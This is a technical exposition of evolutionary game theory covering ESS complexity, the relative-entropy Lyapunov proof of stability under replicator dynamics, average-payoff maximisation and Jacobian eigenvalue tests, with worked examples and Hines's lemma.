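These results left open the exact difficulty of deciding whether a game has an ESS. Conitzer (2018) showed in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains both NP and coNP. A typical problem in this class asks whether some of the variables in a formula can be set so that the formula is true however the others are set. The definition of an ESS has the same structure, since it requires a strategy that does well against every possible invader. Finding a Nash equilibrium is thought to be considerably easier, because a candidate equilibrium is easy to verify.

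Conitzer finds this somewhat ironic, because the ESS is supposed to describe where a simple evolutionary process ends up. But complexity results concern the worst case as games grow, and Conitzer notes that games that arise in practice may have enough structure to be easy to solve.

Testing whether a state is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic can be as hard as testing whether it is an ESS. Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, considers games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In these games, a state is an ESS if and only if it is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, and recognising such a state is still coNP-complete.

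Games with more than two players at a time are even harder. Their equal-payoff equations are polynomial instead of linear, and Ganzfried observes that an ESS may share its support with an equilibrium that isn't an ESS, so a search can't stop at the first solution it finds on each support. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, show that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS in such a game is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers.

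## Why the population returns to an evolutionarily stable strategy

When the population is near an ESS *p*, an individual who played the mixture *p* would earn more than the average. But in the replicator model everyone plays a pure strategy, so there may be no such individual to reproduce. In their 1979 letter, Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund showed that the population still moves to *p*, by finding a function of the state that changes in one direction along every nearby trajectory.

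### The proof

Their function is the product of the shares $x_i$, each raised to the power $p_i$. It is easier to work with the logarithm, in the form of the relative entropy

$$H(x)=\sum_{p_i>0}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{x_i}.$$

The sum runs over the strategies that *p* uses. *H* is finite if all of them are present and infinite if any is missing. The 1979 product is a constant times $e^{-H}$, so it rises exactly when *H* falls.

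First, *H* is zero at *p* and positive everywhere else. For every positive *t*, $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at *t* = 1. Putting $t=x_i/p_i$ gives

$$H(x)=-\sum_{p_i>0}p_i\log\frac{x_i}{p_i}\;\ge\;-\sum_{p_i>0}(x_i-p_i)=1-\sum_{p_i>0}x_i\;\ge\;0.$$

*H* is zero only if every strategy in *p* has exactly its equilibrium share. Those shares already sum to one, so *x* = *p*.

(The letter used a Lagrange multiplier for this step, to show that the product is largest at *p*. Zeeman objected that this doesn't work when *p* lies on the boundary of the simplex, where the usual conditions for a maximum become inequalities. The logarithm avoids the problem. His other objection concerned the neighbourhood in which *p* must beat the average, and the compactness argument in the previous section meets it.)

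Next, differentiate *H* along a trajectory. Only the $x_i$ change, so

$$\dot H=-\sum_i p_i\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=-\sum_i p_i\big[(Ax)_i-x'Ax\big]=-(p'Ax-x'Ax).$$

The logarithm works well here because differentiating it gives a factor of $1/x_i$, which cancels the $x_i$ in the replicator equation. The last bracket is the payoff a *p*-player would get minus the population's average payoff. An ESS is locally superior, so this difference is positive at every state near *p* other than *p* itself, and *H* decreases there.

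The first step from a falling *H* to convergence is to show that populations that start near *p* stay near it. Let *r* be a distance small enough that local superiority holds at every state within *r* of *p*. Over the states at distance exactly *r*, *H* has a positive minimum *m*. A trajectory that starts within *r* of *p* with *H* below *m* can never reach distance *r*, because *H* would have to rise on the way. At every state close enough to *p*, *H* is below *m*, because it is continuous there and zero at *p*.

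Since *H* falls and can't go below zero, it approaches some limit *L*. If *L* were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed and bounded set of states that excludes *p*. On that set the lead of *p* over the average has a positive minimum, so *H* would keep falling at least that fast and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Therefore *L* = 0 and the population converges to *p*, so every ESS is asymptotically stable.

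An ESS that isn't regular, and so falls outside the theorem of Taylor and Jonker, can attract very slowly. Take the game

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

in which strategy 2 ties with strategy 1 against strategy 1 and loses 1 against itself. Strategy 1 is an ESS. If *y* is the share of strategy 2, the replicator equation is $\dot y=-y^2(1-y)$, so 1/*y* increases by about one per unit of time. Getting from 1 percent to half a percent takes about 100 units, and the next halving takes twice as long.

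### The converse

The formula for $\dot H$ holds even when *p* is not an ESS, so *H* falls at every nearby state other than *p* exactly when *p* is locally superior. A state *p* is therefore an ESS exactly when *H* is a strict local Lyapunov function, meaning that *H* is smallest at *p* and strictly decreases at every other nearby state.

The equivalence needs the word "strict" because *H* also never rises in rock–paper–scissors, where the even mixture is not an ESS. There the mixture and the population average both earn zero in every state, so *H* is constant. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) both state the equivalence without "strict", which is correct only if the definition of a Lyapunov function already requires the function to fall.

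The converse doesn't show that only ESSs attract, because some other function might fall where *H* does not. The 1979 letter gives an example from chemistry called the hypercycle, in which each type of molecule helps the next one to copy itself. Suppose there are three types. Type 1 earns $k_1$ against type 3, type 2 earns $k_2$ against type 1, and type 3 earns $k_3$ against type 2. These three constants are positive, and every other payoff is zero. The game's interior equilibrium attracts every interior state, whatever the constants. To see when it is an ESS, substitute $z_3=-z_1-z_2$ in the quadratic form, which gives

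$$z'Az=-\big[k_1z_1^2+(k_1+k_3-k_2)z_1z_2+k_3z_2^2\big].$$

This is negative for all nonzero tangent vectors exactly when $(k_1+k_3-k_2)^2<4k_1k_3$, or equivalently when $\sqrt{k_1}$, $\sqrt{k_2}$ and $\sqrt{k_3}$ could be the sides of a triangle. With constants 1, 1 and 9, the square roots are 1, 1 and 3, which cannot form a triangle, so the equilibrium is not an ESS. *H* then rises in part of the simplex, even though every interior trajectory converges to the equilibrium. With four types in the cycle, *H* is never strict, but the equilibrium still attracts every interior state.

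### When the ESS uses every strategy

The previous section showed that at an interior equilibrium, the lead of *p* over the average is exactly $-z'Az$ with $z=x-p$. So

$$\dot H=(x-p)'A(x-p),$$

with no higher-order terms left out. If *p* is an ESS, the right-hand side is negative at every other state, however far away. The convergence argument no longer needs a small ball around *p*. In its place one can use the set of states at which *H* is no larger than its starting value. This set is closed and stays clear of the boundary, because *H* grows without limit as any share goes to zero. Every interior trajectory therefore converges to *p*.

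If a group of players switches strategies and moves the state by *z*, strategy *i*'s payoff changes by $(Az)_i$. The sum $z'Az=\sum_i z_i(Az)_i$ weights these payoff changes by the changes in the strategies' shares. When it is negative, the strategies people switched to have become less attractive relative to the ones they left, which Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) call self-defeating externalities in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*.

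The global inequality also gives a second proof that an interior ESS is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium. At any other state *x*, $p'Ax>x'Ax$, so *p* is a better reply to *x* than *x* is, and *x* is not an equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm trace the idea of a strategy that does better than the average in every state to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who used the term "unbeatable strategy" in a 1967 study of sex ratios.

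If $z'Az$ is instead positive for every nonzero tangent vector, *H* rises everywhere, and, as Chen and colleagues state, every interior orbit except the equilibrium itself approaches the boundary.

A population that lacks one of the strategies in *p* can't converge to *p*, because the missing share stays at zero and *H* stays infinite. But even a tiny initial share is enough for convergence. In Hawk–Dove, the share of Hawks grows exponentially at a rate of about 1 while they are rare, so from one in a million they take about 14 units of time to become a substantial part of the population. Their share then converges to one half.

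An interior ESS of a matrix game is globally stable, so the population returns to it unless the disturbance wipes out a strategy that was in use. Taylor and Jonker state this for every regular ESS, but the coordination game from the first section is a counterexample, because both its pure strategies are regular ESSs and each attracts only part of the simplex. If *p* is strategy 1 and *x* is its share, $\dot H=-2(2x-1)(1-x)$, so *H* falls when *x* is above one half and rises when *x* is below it.

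There is a simple condition that rules this out. Suppose $z'Az<0$ for every nonzero tangent vector, and let *p* be a symmetric Nash equilibrium anywhere in the simplex. Then

$$\dot H=(x-p)'Ap+(x-p)'A(x-p).$$

The first term is zero or less because *p* is a best reply to itself, and the second is negative. So the population converges to *p* from every state in which all of *p*'s strategies are present. In the worked example, $z'Az=-(a-b)^2+\alpha b^2$, which is negative for all α below zero. For −8 < α < 0, the population converges to the interior equilibrium from every interior state. For α ≤ −8, it converges to the mixture of strategies 1 and 2 from every state in which both are present.

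Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that this calculation requires only that *p* does better than the average in every other state. The payoffs don't have to come from a matrix, so the proof also covers games whose payoffs depend nonlinearly on the state, as travel times do in traffic, and it extends to a continuum of strategies. *Metadynamics and Replicator Equations* (2026) uses the same Lyapunov function, relative entropy, to study metadynamics, a technique that speeds up molecular simulations by discouraging them from revisiting places they have already been. There the states are probability distributions on a circle, and the equilibrium is the uniform distribution.

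### Two calculations

Take Hawk–Dove with 10 percent Hawks. The ESS has one half of each, so

$$H=\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.511.$$

When the share of Hawks is *h* = 0.1, Hawks earn 1.7, Doves earn 0.9 and the average is 0.98. Someone playing each strategy half the time would earn 1.3, 0.32 more than the average, so $\dot H=-0.32$. The quadratic form $z'Az=-2(h-\tfrac12)^2$ also equals −0.32 here. In the exact solution, after 0.1 units of time the share of Hawks is 0.107 and *H* is about 0.479. *H* has fallen by 0.031, slightly less than 0.1 × 0.32, because it falls more slowly as the population approaches equilibrium.

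In the worked example with α = −1, the equilibrium is (19, 11, 7)/37. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 each make up a quarter of the population and strategy 3 makes up half.

| Strategy | Equilibrium share | Current share | Payoff | Rate of change of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.25 | 3.25 | +0.203 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.359 |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.50 | 2.75 | +0.156 |

*H* is about 0.237. The average payoff is 2.4375, and a player who mixed in the equilibrium proportions would earn 92/37 ≈ 2.486, so $\dot H=2.4375-92/37\approx-0.049$. The first two entries of *z* are *a* = −39/148 and *b* = −7/148, so the direct formula gives the same value, $-(a-b)^2-b^2=-29/592\approx-0.049$.

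At this state only strategy 1 is moving towards its equilibrium share. Strategy 2 is too rare and getting rarer, while strategy 3 is too common and spreading. The squared straight-line distance to the equilibrium is growing at a rate of 0.024, so it can't serve as a Lyapunov function in this game. *H* can, because it weights the errors in the shares differently.

### What *H* measures

*H* is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory. If a strategy is drawn at random according to *p*, the ratio $p_i/x_i$ is how much likelier that draw was under *p* than under *x*, and *H* is the average of the logarithm of this ratio. In the Hawk–Dove example, $e^{0.511} \approx 5/3$, so draws from the half-and-half state favour that state over the 10-percent state by a geometric mean factor of about 5/3. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* calls *H* "potential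 information", which decreases as the system converges.

*H* isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because exchanging the two states changes its value. Reversing the roles in the same example gives 0.368 instead of 0.511. Very close to an interior *p*, however, the difference disappears. Expanding the logarithm to second order, and using the fact that the entries of *z* sum to zero, gives

$$H\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{p_i}.$$

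An error of one percentage point therefore increases *H* more when the strategy is rare. In Hawk–Dove, when the Hawk share is a small distance *d* from one half, *H* is approximately $2d^2$ and $\dot H=-2d^2$. So *H* decays like $e^{-t}$ and *d* like $e^{-t/2}$, which matches the earlier direct solution. *H* also bounds how far a disturbance can push a population, as shown later.

The sum $\sum_i z_i^2/x_i$ is the squared length of a small step *z* from the state *x* in the Shahshahani metric, which measures lengths inside the simplex. The mathematician Siavash Shahshahani brought this metric into population biology. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) notes that the metric diverges at the boundary. This causes no problem for the replicator dynamic, because it never reaches the boundary from the interior in finite time.

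With this metric, the replicator dynamic becomes a form of hill-climbing when *A* is symmetric, meaning that both players in any encounter receive the same payoff. Let $V(x)=\tfrac12x'Ax$, half the average payoff. For symmetric *A*, a small step *ξ* changes *V* by $\sum_i(Ax)_i\xi_i$. The direction of steepest ascent is the tangent vector *v* for which

$$\sum_i\frac{v_i\xi_i}{x_i}=\sum_i(Ax)_i\xi_i\quad\text{for every tangent vector }\xi.$$

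The vector $v$ with $v_i=x_i[(Ax)_i-x'Ax]$ satisfies this, because the average-payoff term is multiplied by $\sum_i\xi_i=0$. This $v$ is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The replicator dynamic is therefore a gradient flow, so the population always moves in the direction that raises average payoff fastest for a step of given Shahshahani length. Population geneticists know this as Kimura's maximal principle.

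Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for whether the dynamic is a gradient flow in this metric. For a payoff matrix, it requires

$$a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=a_{ik}+a_{kj}+a_{ji}$$

for every three strategies. The condition holds exactly when adding constants to the columns can make the matrix symmetric, which is always possible with two strategies. In the worked example one side is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the other is 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. The adjustable payoff α appears on neither side, so the dynamic is not a gradient flow for any α.

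### Does an ESS maximise average payoff?

It does for symmetric *A*, at least locally. Along a trajectory the average payoff changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x'Ax=2\sum_i x_i\big[(Ax)_i-x'Ax\big]^2,$$

which is twice the variance of payoffs in the population and so is never negative. This is one precise version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which equated the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. When *A* is symmetric, the ESSs are exactly the asymptotically stable states, as the previous section mentioned. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that they are also exactly the strict local maxima of average payoff.

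The population may reach a local maximum of average payoff that is not the highest one. In a coordination game, suppose players earn 1 for matching on strategy 1, 2 for matching on strategy 2 and nothing otherwise. If more than two-thirds of the population starts on strategy 1, everyone ends up playing it. Average payoff rises throughout, but only to 1, while it would be 2 if everyone played strategy 2.

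Without symmetry the claim fails, even in Hawk–Dove. With *x* as the share of Hawks, the average payoff is

$$x(2-3x)+(1-x)(1-x)=1-2x^2.$$

The average payoff is highest at *x* = 0, where everyone is a Dove and earns 1. A population that starts with 10 percent Hawks has an average payoff of 0.98, which falls steadily as the population approaches its ESS, where everyone earns one half.

Adding constants to the columns, as in the first section, turns Hawk–Dove into a symmetric game with an average payoff of $2x(1-x)$, which is highest at the ESS. This does not change the dynamic, so the population in the original game moves toward higher values of $2x(1-x)$, even though that is not the average payoff the animals receive.

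At an interior equilibrium it is easy to see what goes wrong in general. With $x=p+z$,

$$x'Ax=p'Ap+p'Az+z'Az.$$

When the population moves from an interior ESS *p* to a nearby state *p* + *z*, average payoff changes by $p'Az + z'Az$, where *A* is the payoff matrix. The second term is negative, but the first is linear in *z*, so some small step raises average payoff unless $p'Az$ is zero for every tangent vector *z*. That happens exactly when a *p*-player earns the same against every pure strategy. In Hawk–Dove, someone who plays each strategy half the time earns 1½ against a Dove and loses ½ against a Hawk, so everybody benefits from having more Doves around. This benefit goes to the Doves' opponents, however, and under the replicator equation a strategy's share grows only when its own users earn more than average.

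Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, state as a theorem that every ESS is a strict local maximum of average payoff, without assuming symmetry. The theorem is false. Their proof shows that $z'Az$ is negative but omits the linear term. A three-type hypercycle with constants 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, which appears earlier in the same chapter, is a counterexample. The square roots of the constants, about 0.50, 0.55 and 0.59, are the sides of a triangle, so the equilibrium is an ESS. The average payoff is 0.098 at this equilibrium, about (0.33, 0.28, 0.39), but reaches its maximum of 0.101 at about (0.27, 0.38, 0.35).

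If a *p*-player earns the same against every pure strategy, an interior ESS maximises average payoff over the whole simplex, because only the negative term $z'Az$ remains. This condition holds for games whose payoff matrix has each row equal to the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Bratus and colleagues call these circulant matrices. They meet the condition because their interior equilibrium gives every strategy an equal share and their columns all have the same sum. An example is rock–paper–scissors in which a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. Its matrix isn't symmetric, and the population spirals inwards instead of taking the steepest path, but the even mixture is an ESS and gives the highest average payoff.

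## The Jacobian test step by step

We can use the relative entropy *H* to prove that a population returns to an ESS. At other equilibria, *H* may rise in some directions even though the population returns, as in the hypercycle with constants 1, 1 and 9, so we need a different method. Linearisation replaces the replicator equation near a rest point with its best linear approximation. We can solve this linear equation explicitly, without guessing a Lyapunov function, and the solutions also give the speed of return.

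In Hawk–Dove, this is the earlier equation $\dot d\approx-\tfrac12 d$, whose coefficient −½ is the slope of the right-hand side at the equilibrium. With more strategies, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian *J*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the derivative of $\dot x_i$ with respect to $x_j$. A small displacement *z* then obeys $\dot z\approx Jz$.

An eigenvalue of *J* is a number λ with $Jz=\lambda z$ for some nonzero vector *z*, the eigenvector. A displacement along *z* changes like $e^{\lambda t}$, so it shrinks if λ is negative. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs $a\pm ib$. The displacement then rotates while its size changes like $e^{at}$, so it shrinks if the real part *a* is negative. According to Sandholm (2009), *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, a rest point of the original equation attracts nearby states at an exponential rate if all the relevant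 eigenvalues have negative real parts, and it is unstable if any of them has a positive real part. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear equation does not determine whether the rest point is stable.

### The formula, and the directions that matter

The average payoff $x'Ax$ contains $x_j$ twice, once as a player's strategy and once as an opponent's, so its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is $(Ax)_j+(x'A)_j$. Let *p* be a rest point with average payoff $v=p'Ap$. The product rule gives

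$$J_{ij}=\delta_{ij}\big[(Ap)_i-v\big]+p_i\big[a_{ij}-(Ap)_j-(p'A)_j\big],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. At an interior equilibrium every strategy earns *v*, so the first term vanishes and $J_{ij}=p_i[a_{ij}-v-(p'A)_j]$.

In the worked example with α = 2, the equilibrium is *p* = (13, 11, 10)/34 and *v* = 87/34. The column averages $p'A$ are (91, 75, 95)/34, and so

$$J=\frac{1}{1156}\begin{pmatrix}-1430&-1664&-156\\-88&-1034&-2002\\-1440&-260&-800\end{pmatrix}.$$

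This matrix has three eigenvalues, but only two describe how the population responds to a displacement. Shares always sum to one, so the entries of any displacement sum to zero. Vectors with this property are called tangent vectors, and they form a space of dimension *n* − 1. The Jacobian sends tangent vectors to tangent vectors, which follows from adding up the replicator equation over all strategies. If *s* is the sum of the shares, it changes at the rate $(1-s)\,x'Ax$, whose derivative with respect to each $x_j$ at *s* = 1 is −*v*. Each column of *J* therefore sums to −*v* (−2958/1156 = −87/34 in the matrix above), and the entries of *Jz* sum to −*v* times the sum of the entries of *z*, which is zero when *z* is a tangent vector.

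The *n* − 1 eigenvalues that belong to this space are the tangent eigenvalues. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, calls them the "relevant eigenvalues". For an interior equilibrium the formula becomes simpler on tangent vectors, because the terms with *v* cancel:

$$(Jz)_i=p_i\big[(Az)_i-p'Az\big],\qquad\text{or}\qquad Jz=QAz\ \text{ with }\ Q=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp'.$$

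Here diag(*p*) is the matrix with the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The displacement changes the payoff of strategy *i* by $(Az)_i$ and the payoff of a *p*-player by $p'Az$. The share of strategy *i* initially changes at a rate equal to that share times the first payoff change minus the second.

### Eliminating a share or projecting

Taylor and Jonker's proof contains a simple rule for extracting the tangent eigenvalues. Choose any strategy *j*, subtract column *j* of the Jacobian from every other column, and delete row *j* and column *j*. The rule works because $z_j$ is minus the sum of the other entries, so replacing $z_j$ in *Jz* amounts to subtracting its column. Eliminating strategy 3 from the matrix above leaves

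$$\frac{1}{1156}\begin{pmatrix}-1274&-1508\\1914&968\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and their product is its determinant. The trace here is −0.265 and the determinant is 1.237, so the eigenvalues are about −0.13 ± 1.10*i*. Both have negative real parts, so the equilibrium attracts nearby states.

At an interior equilibrium one can skip the full Jacobian. Let $\hat Q$ be *Q* without its last row and column, and let *D* be the matrix from the ESS test, with entries $d_{ij}=a_{ij}-a_{in}-a_{nj}+a_{nn}$. Since every row of *Q* sums to zero, subtracting the payoff of strategy *n* from all payoffs doesn't change $QAz$. What remains of *Az* is then *Dw*, where *w* lists the first *n* − 1 entries of *z*. So the reduced matrix is

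$$\hat QD.$$

Both tests therefore use the matrix $D$. An interior equilibrium is an ESS if $D+D'$ is negative definite, and it passes the Jacobian test if the eigenvalues of $\hat QD$ have negative real parts.

The other method keeps all *n* coordinates. The matrix $\Phi=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'$, with **1** the vector of ones, subtracts from each entry of a vector the average of its entries. The result is always a tangent vector, and Φ leaves tangent vectors as they are. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, suggests computing the eigenvalues of *J*Φ and ignoring the zero that belongs to the eigenvector **1**. In practice this means subtracting from each entry of *J* the average of its row. For α = 2 the result is approximately

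$$J\Phi\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.30&-0.50&0.80\\0.82&0.01&-0.83\\-0.52&0.50&0.03\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −0.13 ± 1.10*i* and 0. If a tangent eigenvalue also happens to be zero, *J*Φ has two zeros, and only one of them may be ignored. Elimination avoids this ambiguity, while projection is often easier to program because it treats all strategies alike.

### The extra eigenvalue

Without either step, the Jacobian of the example has a third eigenvalue, −87/34 or about −2.56. Its eigenvector is the equilibrium itself. Putting *z* = *p* into the formula for *J* gives, at any rest point,

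$$Jp=-v\,p .$$

This spurious eigenvalue describes how the replicator equation behaves when the shares do not sum to one, which cannot happen in a population. A solution that starts at *sp*, a multiple of the equilibrium, stays on the line through *p* and the origin, and *s* obeys $\dot s=vs^2(1-s)$. After a small disturbance, *s* returns to one if *v* is positive and moves away if *v* is negative. The value −*v* also depends on how the average payoff is written. Writing it as $x'Ax/\sum_i x_i$ changes nothing on the simplex but makes the extra eigenvalue zero.

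The spurious eigenvalue −*v* depends on where one puts the zero of the payoff scale. Subtracting a constant *k* from every payoff leaves the replicator dynamic unchanged but adds $kp_i$ to every entry in row *i* of *J*. This doesn't change how *J* acts on tangent vectors, because their entries sum to zero, but it raises the spurious eigenvalue from −*v* to *k* − *v*. With *k* = 3, the example at α = 2 has an average payoff of −15/34 at equilibrium, and the computed eigenvalues are −0.13 ± 1.10*i* and +0.44. Requiring all three to have negative real parts would lead to the wrong conclusion that the equilibrium is unstable. The same error arises in any model whose payoffs are costs, because *v* is then negative at every rest point.

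A negative spurious eigenvalue can also make the trace negative at an unstable equilibrium, so checking only the trace can miss the instability. At α = 3.5, the tangent eigenvalues have positive real parts and sum to 0.14, but the trace of the full 3 × 3 matrix is −2.58 because it includes the spurious eigenvalue, −*v* = −2.72.

The extra eigenvalue is easy to include by mistake. Bratus and colleagues exclude it correctly in their analysis of the hypercycle, but it appears in the statement of their result. After a change of coordinates, each type in a hypercycle of *n* types earns the share of the type before it, and the equilibrium is the even mixture. Their proposition gives the eigenvalues as $\tfrac1n e^{2\pi ij/n}$ for *j* from 0 to *n* − 1. The formula is right for *j* = 1 to *n* − 1, which gives the tangent eigenvalues. These all have negative real parts for two or three types, but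 some have positive real parts for five or more. With four types the largest real part is zero, and Bratus and colleagues need a Lyapunov function to show that the equilibrium attracts. For *j* = 0 the formula gives +1/*n*, which would make every hypercycle unstable. The correct value, which their proof uses, is −1/*n*, the negative of the average payoff.

### What unused strategies add

Suppose now that *p* uses only strategies 1 to *k*. For an unused strategy *i*, $p_i=0$ and only the first term of the formula for *J* survives, so its row has a single entry that may differ from zero, on the diagonal. With the strategies in use listed first, the Jacobian takes the form

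$$J=\begin{pmatrix}G&*\\0&R\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\operatorname{diag}\big((Ap)_i-v\big)_{i>k}.$$

*G* is the Jacobian of the game restricted to the strategies in use. The entries marked by the star don't affect the eigenvalues of *J*, which are those of *G* together with the diagonal entries of *R*.

One of them is the spurious −*v*, which comes from *G*. To see that all the others are tangent eigenvalues, note that the entries of *p* sum to one, so *p* is not a tangent vector. The tangent space and *p* together span all *n* dimensions, and *J* keeps the two apart. Removing −*v* once therefore leaves exactly the tangent eigenvalues. The smaller game supplies *k* − 1 of them, the internal eigenvalues. The remaining *n* − *k* are transversal eigenvalues, one for each unused strategy:

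$$\text{payoff of the unused strategy against } p\;-\;v .$$

Each strategy absent at an equilibrium has a transversal eigenvalue, which is the per-capita growth rate of a few newcomers who use that strategy. At a corner where everyone plays *i*, all the tangent eigenvalues are transversal, and the one for each other strategy *j* is $a_{ji}-a_{ii}$.

In the worked example, the rest point that mixes strategies 1 and 2 has the internal eigenvalue −3(1 − α)/(4 − α) and the transversal eigenvalue (8 + α)/(4 − α). At α = −1 these are −1.2 and +1.4, and because their signs differ, the rest point is a saddle. The transversal eigenvalue changes sign at α = −8, where the interior equilibrium reaches the edge and merges with this rest point. The corner where everyone plays strategy 2 has eigenvalues 1 − α and 4 − α, which are both negative only if α is above 4.

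The spurious eigenvalue can equal a genuine one. Bratus and colleagues study a game in which each type's payoff equals its share of the population. When all but one of the *n* types are present in equal numbers, the average payoff is 1/(*n* − 1) and the absent type earns nothing, so its transversal eigenvalue is −1/(*n* − 1). The spurious eigenvalue has the same value, so the number appears twice in the full list, but only one copy counts.

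Transversal eigenvalues can determine which types survive. Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics*, consider games in which type *i* earns a fixed positive amount $s_i$ against every other type and nothing against its own. At a rest point with average payoff $v$, each type present has share $1-v/s_i$. An absent type *j* has the transversal eigenvalue $s_j-v$, so it stays out if $s_j$ is below $v$. With amounts of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the first two types coexist in the ratio 5 to 4 and the average payoff is 0.444. The third type dies out at a rate of 0.144, while an error in the ratio of the first two shrinks at a rate of 0.444, so the third type takes about three times as long to halve as the error does. If the third type earned 0.5, it would invade.

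Checking these differences first avoids computing many eigenvalues, as Nassor, Biermé and colleagues (2026) point out in *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity*, but it doesn't replace the internal test. They generated random ten-species Lotka–Volterra systems, which model the population sizes of competing species and have a Jacobian with the same block form. Every system had at least one state that no absent species could invade, but with one choice of interaction strengths, 3.7 percent of the systems had no stable state.

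### Hines's lemma

The ESS test depends on the sign of $z'Az$, while the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium are those of the product *QA*. A lemma Hines published in 1980 connects the two.

*Lemma.* Let *Q* be a symmetric matrix with $Q\mathbf 1=0$ and $y'Qy>0$ for every nonzero tangent vector *y*. Let *B* be a matrix with $z'Bz<0$ for every nonzero tangent vector *z*. Then every eigenvalue of *QB* on the tangent space has a negative real part.

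Let λ be an eigenvalue, possibly complex, and *u* a corresponding eigenvector, a nonzero vector with complex entries that sum to zero, so that $QBu=\lambda u$. A bar denotes the complex conjugate.

1. *Q* maps the tangent space onto itself. The entries of *Qy* sum to zero because *Q* is symmetric and $Q\mathbf 1=0$, and *Qy* is not zero for a nonzero tangent *y* because $y'Qy>0$. So there is a nonzero tangent vector *y* with $Qy=u$.
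2. The eigenvalue equation now reads $Q(Bu-\lambda y)=0$. The only vectors that *Q* turns into zero are multiples of **1**, so $Bu=\lambda y+c\mathbf 1$ for some number *c*.
3. Multiply from the left by $\bar u'$. The term with *c* disappears, because the entries of *u* sum to zero. Since $\bar u'=\bar y'Q$, what is left is $\bar u'Bu=\lambda\,\bar y'Qy$.
4. Write $u=r+is$ and $y=g+ih$ with real *r*, *s*, *g* and *h*. Then $\bar y'Qy=g'Qg+h'Qh$, which is real and positive, and the real part of $\bar u'Bu$ is $r'Br+s'Bs$, which is negative.

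Comparing the real parts on the two sides gives

$$\operatorname{Re}\lambda=\frac{r'Br+s'Bs}{g'Qg+h'Qh}<0 .$$

Sandholm's version of the proof leaves out the term with *c* in step 2, which is harmless because step 3 removes the term anyway.

### A regular ESS passes the test

Taylor and Jonker's theorem states that at a regular ESS all *n* − 1 tangent eigenvalues have negative real parts.

Take an interior ESS first. The matrix $Q=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp'$ is symmetric, and $Q\mathbf 1=p-p=0$. For any vector *y*,

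$$y'Qy=\sum_i p_iy_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_iy_i\Big)^2 ,$$

which is the variance of $y_i$ when *i* is drawn at random according to *p*. It is zero only if all the $y_i$ are equal, and the only tangent vector with equal entries is zero. So *Q* meets the conditions of the lemma. The payoff matrix meets them too, since $z'Az<0$ for nonzero tangent vectors is exactly the ESS condition.

If the ESS leaves some strategies unused, the ESS condition still holds in the smaller game restricted to the strategies in use, so the internal eigenvalues have negative real parts by the same argument. The transversal eigenvalues are negative because at a regular ESS every unused strategy earns strictly less than the average.

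Taylor and Jonker proved the theorem in 1978, before Hines's lemma, by showing that $\sum_i z_i^2/p_i$ falls along every trajectory of the linear equation. The sum's rate of change is $2z'Az$, and close to the equilibrium the sum is approximately 2*H*. They called their proof awkward, because the block form of the Jacobian does not fit neatly with the tangent space. Counting the spurious eigenvalue separately, as above, avoids this difficulty.

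The theorem needs regularity to guarantee an exponential rate of return. In the earlier game where the population returns to strategy 1 ever more slowly, the unused strategy earns the same payoff as strategy 1 at equilibrium, so the transversal eigenvalue is zero.

When payoffs depend nonlinearly on the state, the matrix of payoff derivatives at *p* replaces *A*. A zero eigenvalue can then occur even if every strategy is in use. In Sandholm's two-strategy example, strategy 2 always earns 0 and strategy 1 earns $d^3+\varepsilon d$, where *d* is the share of strategy 2 minus one half. The half-and-half state is an ESS for every ε ≥ 0. Near it, the replicator equation is approximately $\dot d=-\tfrac14(d^3+\varepsilon d)$, so the tangent eigenvalue is −ε/4. When ε = 0, this eigenvalue is zero and the distance to equilibrium shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$. The definition of a regular ESS excludes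 this case by requiring the payoff disadvantage of a deviation to grow in proportion to its size.

Some equilibria that pass the Jacobian test are not ESSs, so the converse of the theorem is false. The theorem applies to continuous time, because a population with discrete generations can overshoot the equilibrium.

### The worked example for every α

At an interior equilibrium with three strategies, both tangent eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the Jacobian restricted to the tangent space has a negative trace and a positive determinant. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) applies this criterion to another three-strategy replicator model and adds that it is inconclusive when the determinant is zero, or when the trace is zero and the determinant is positive.

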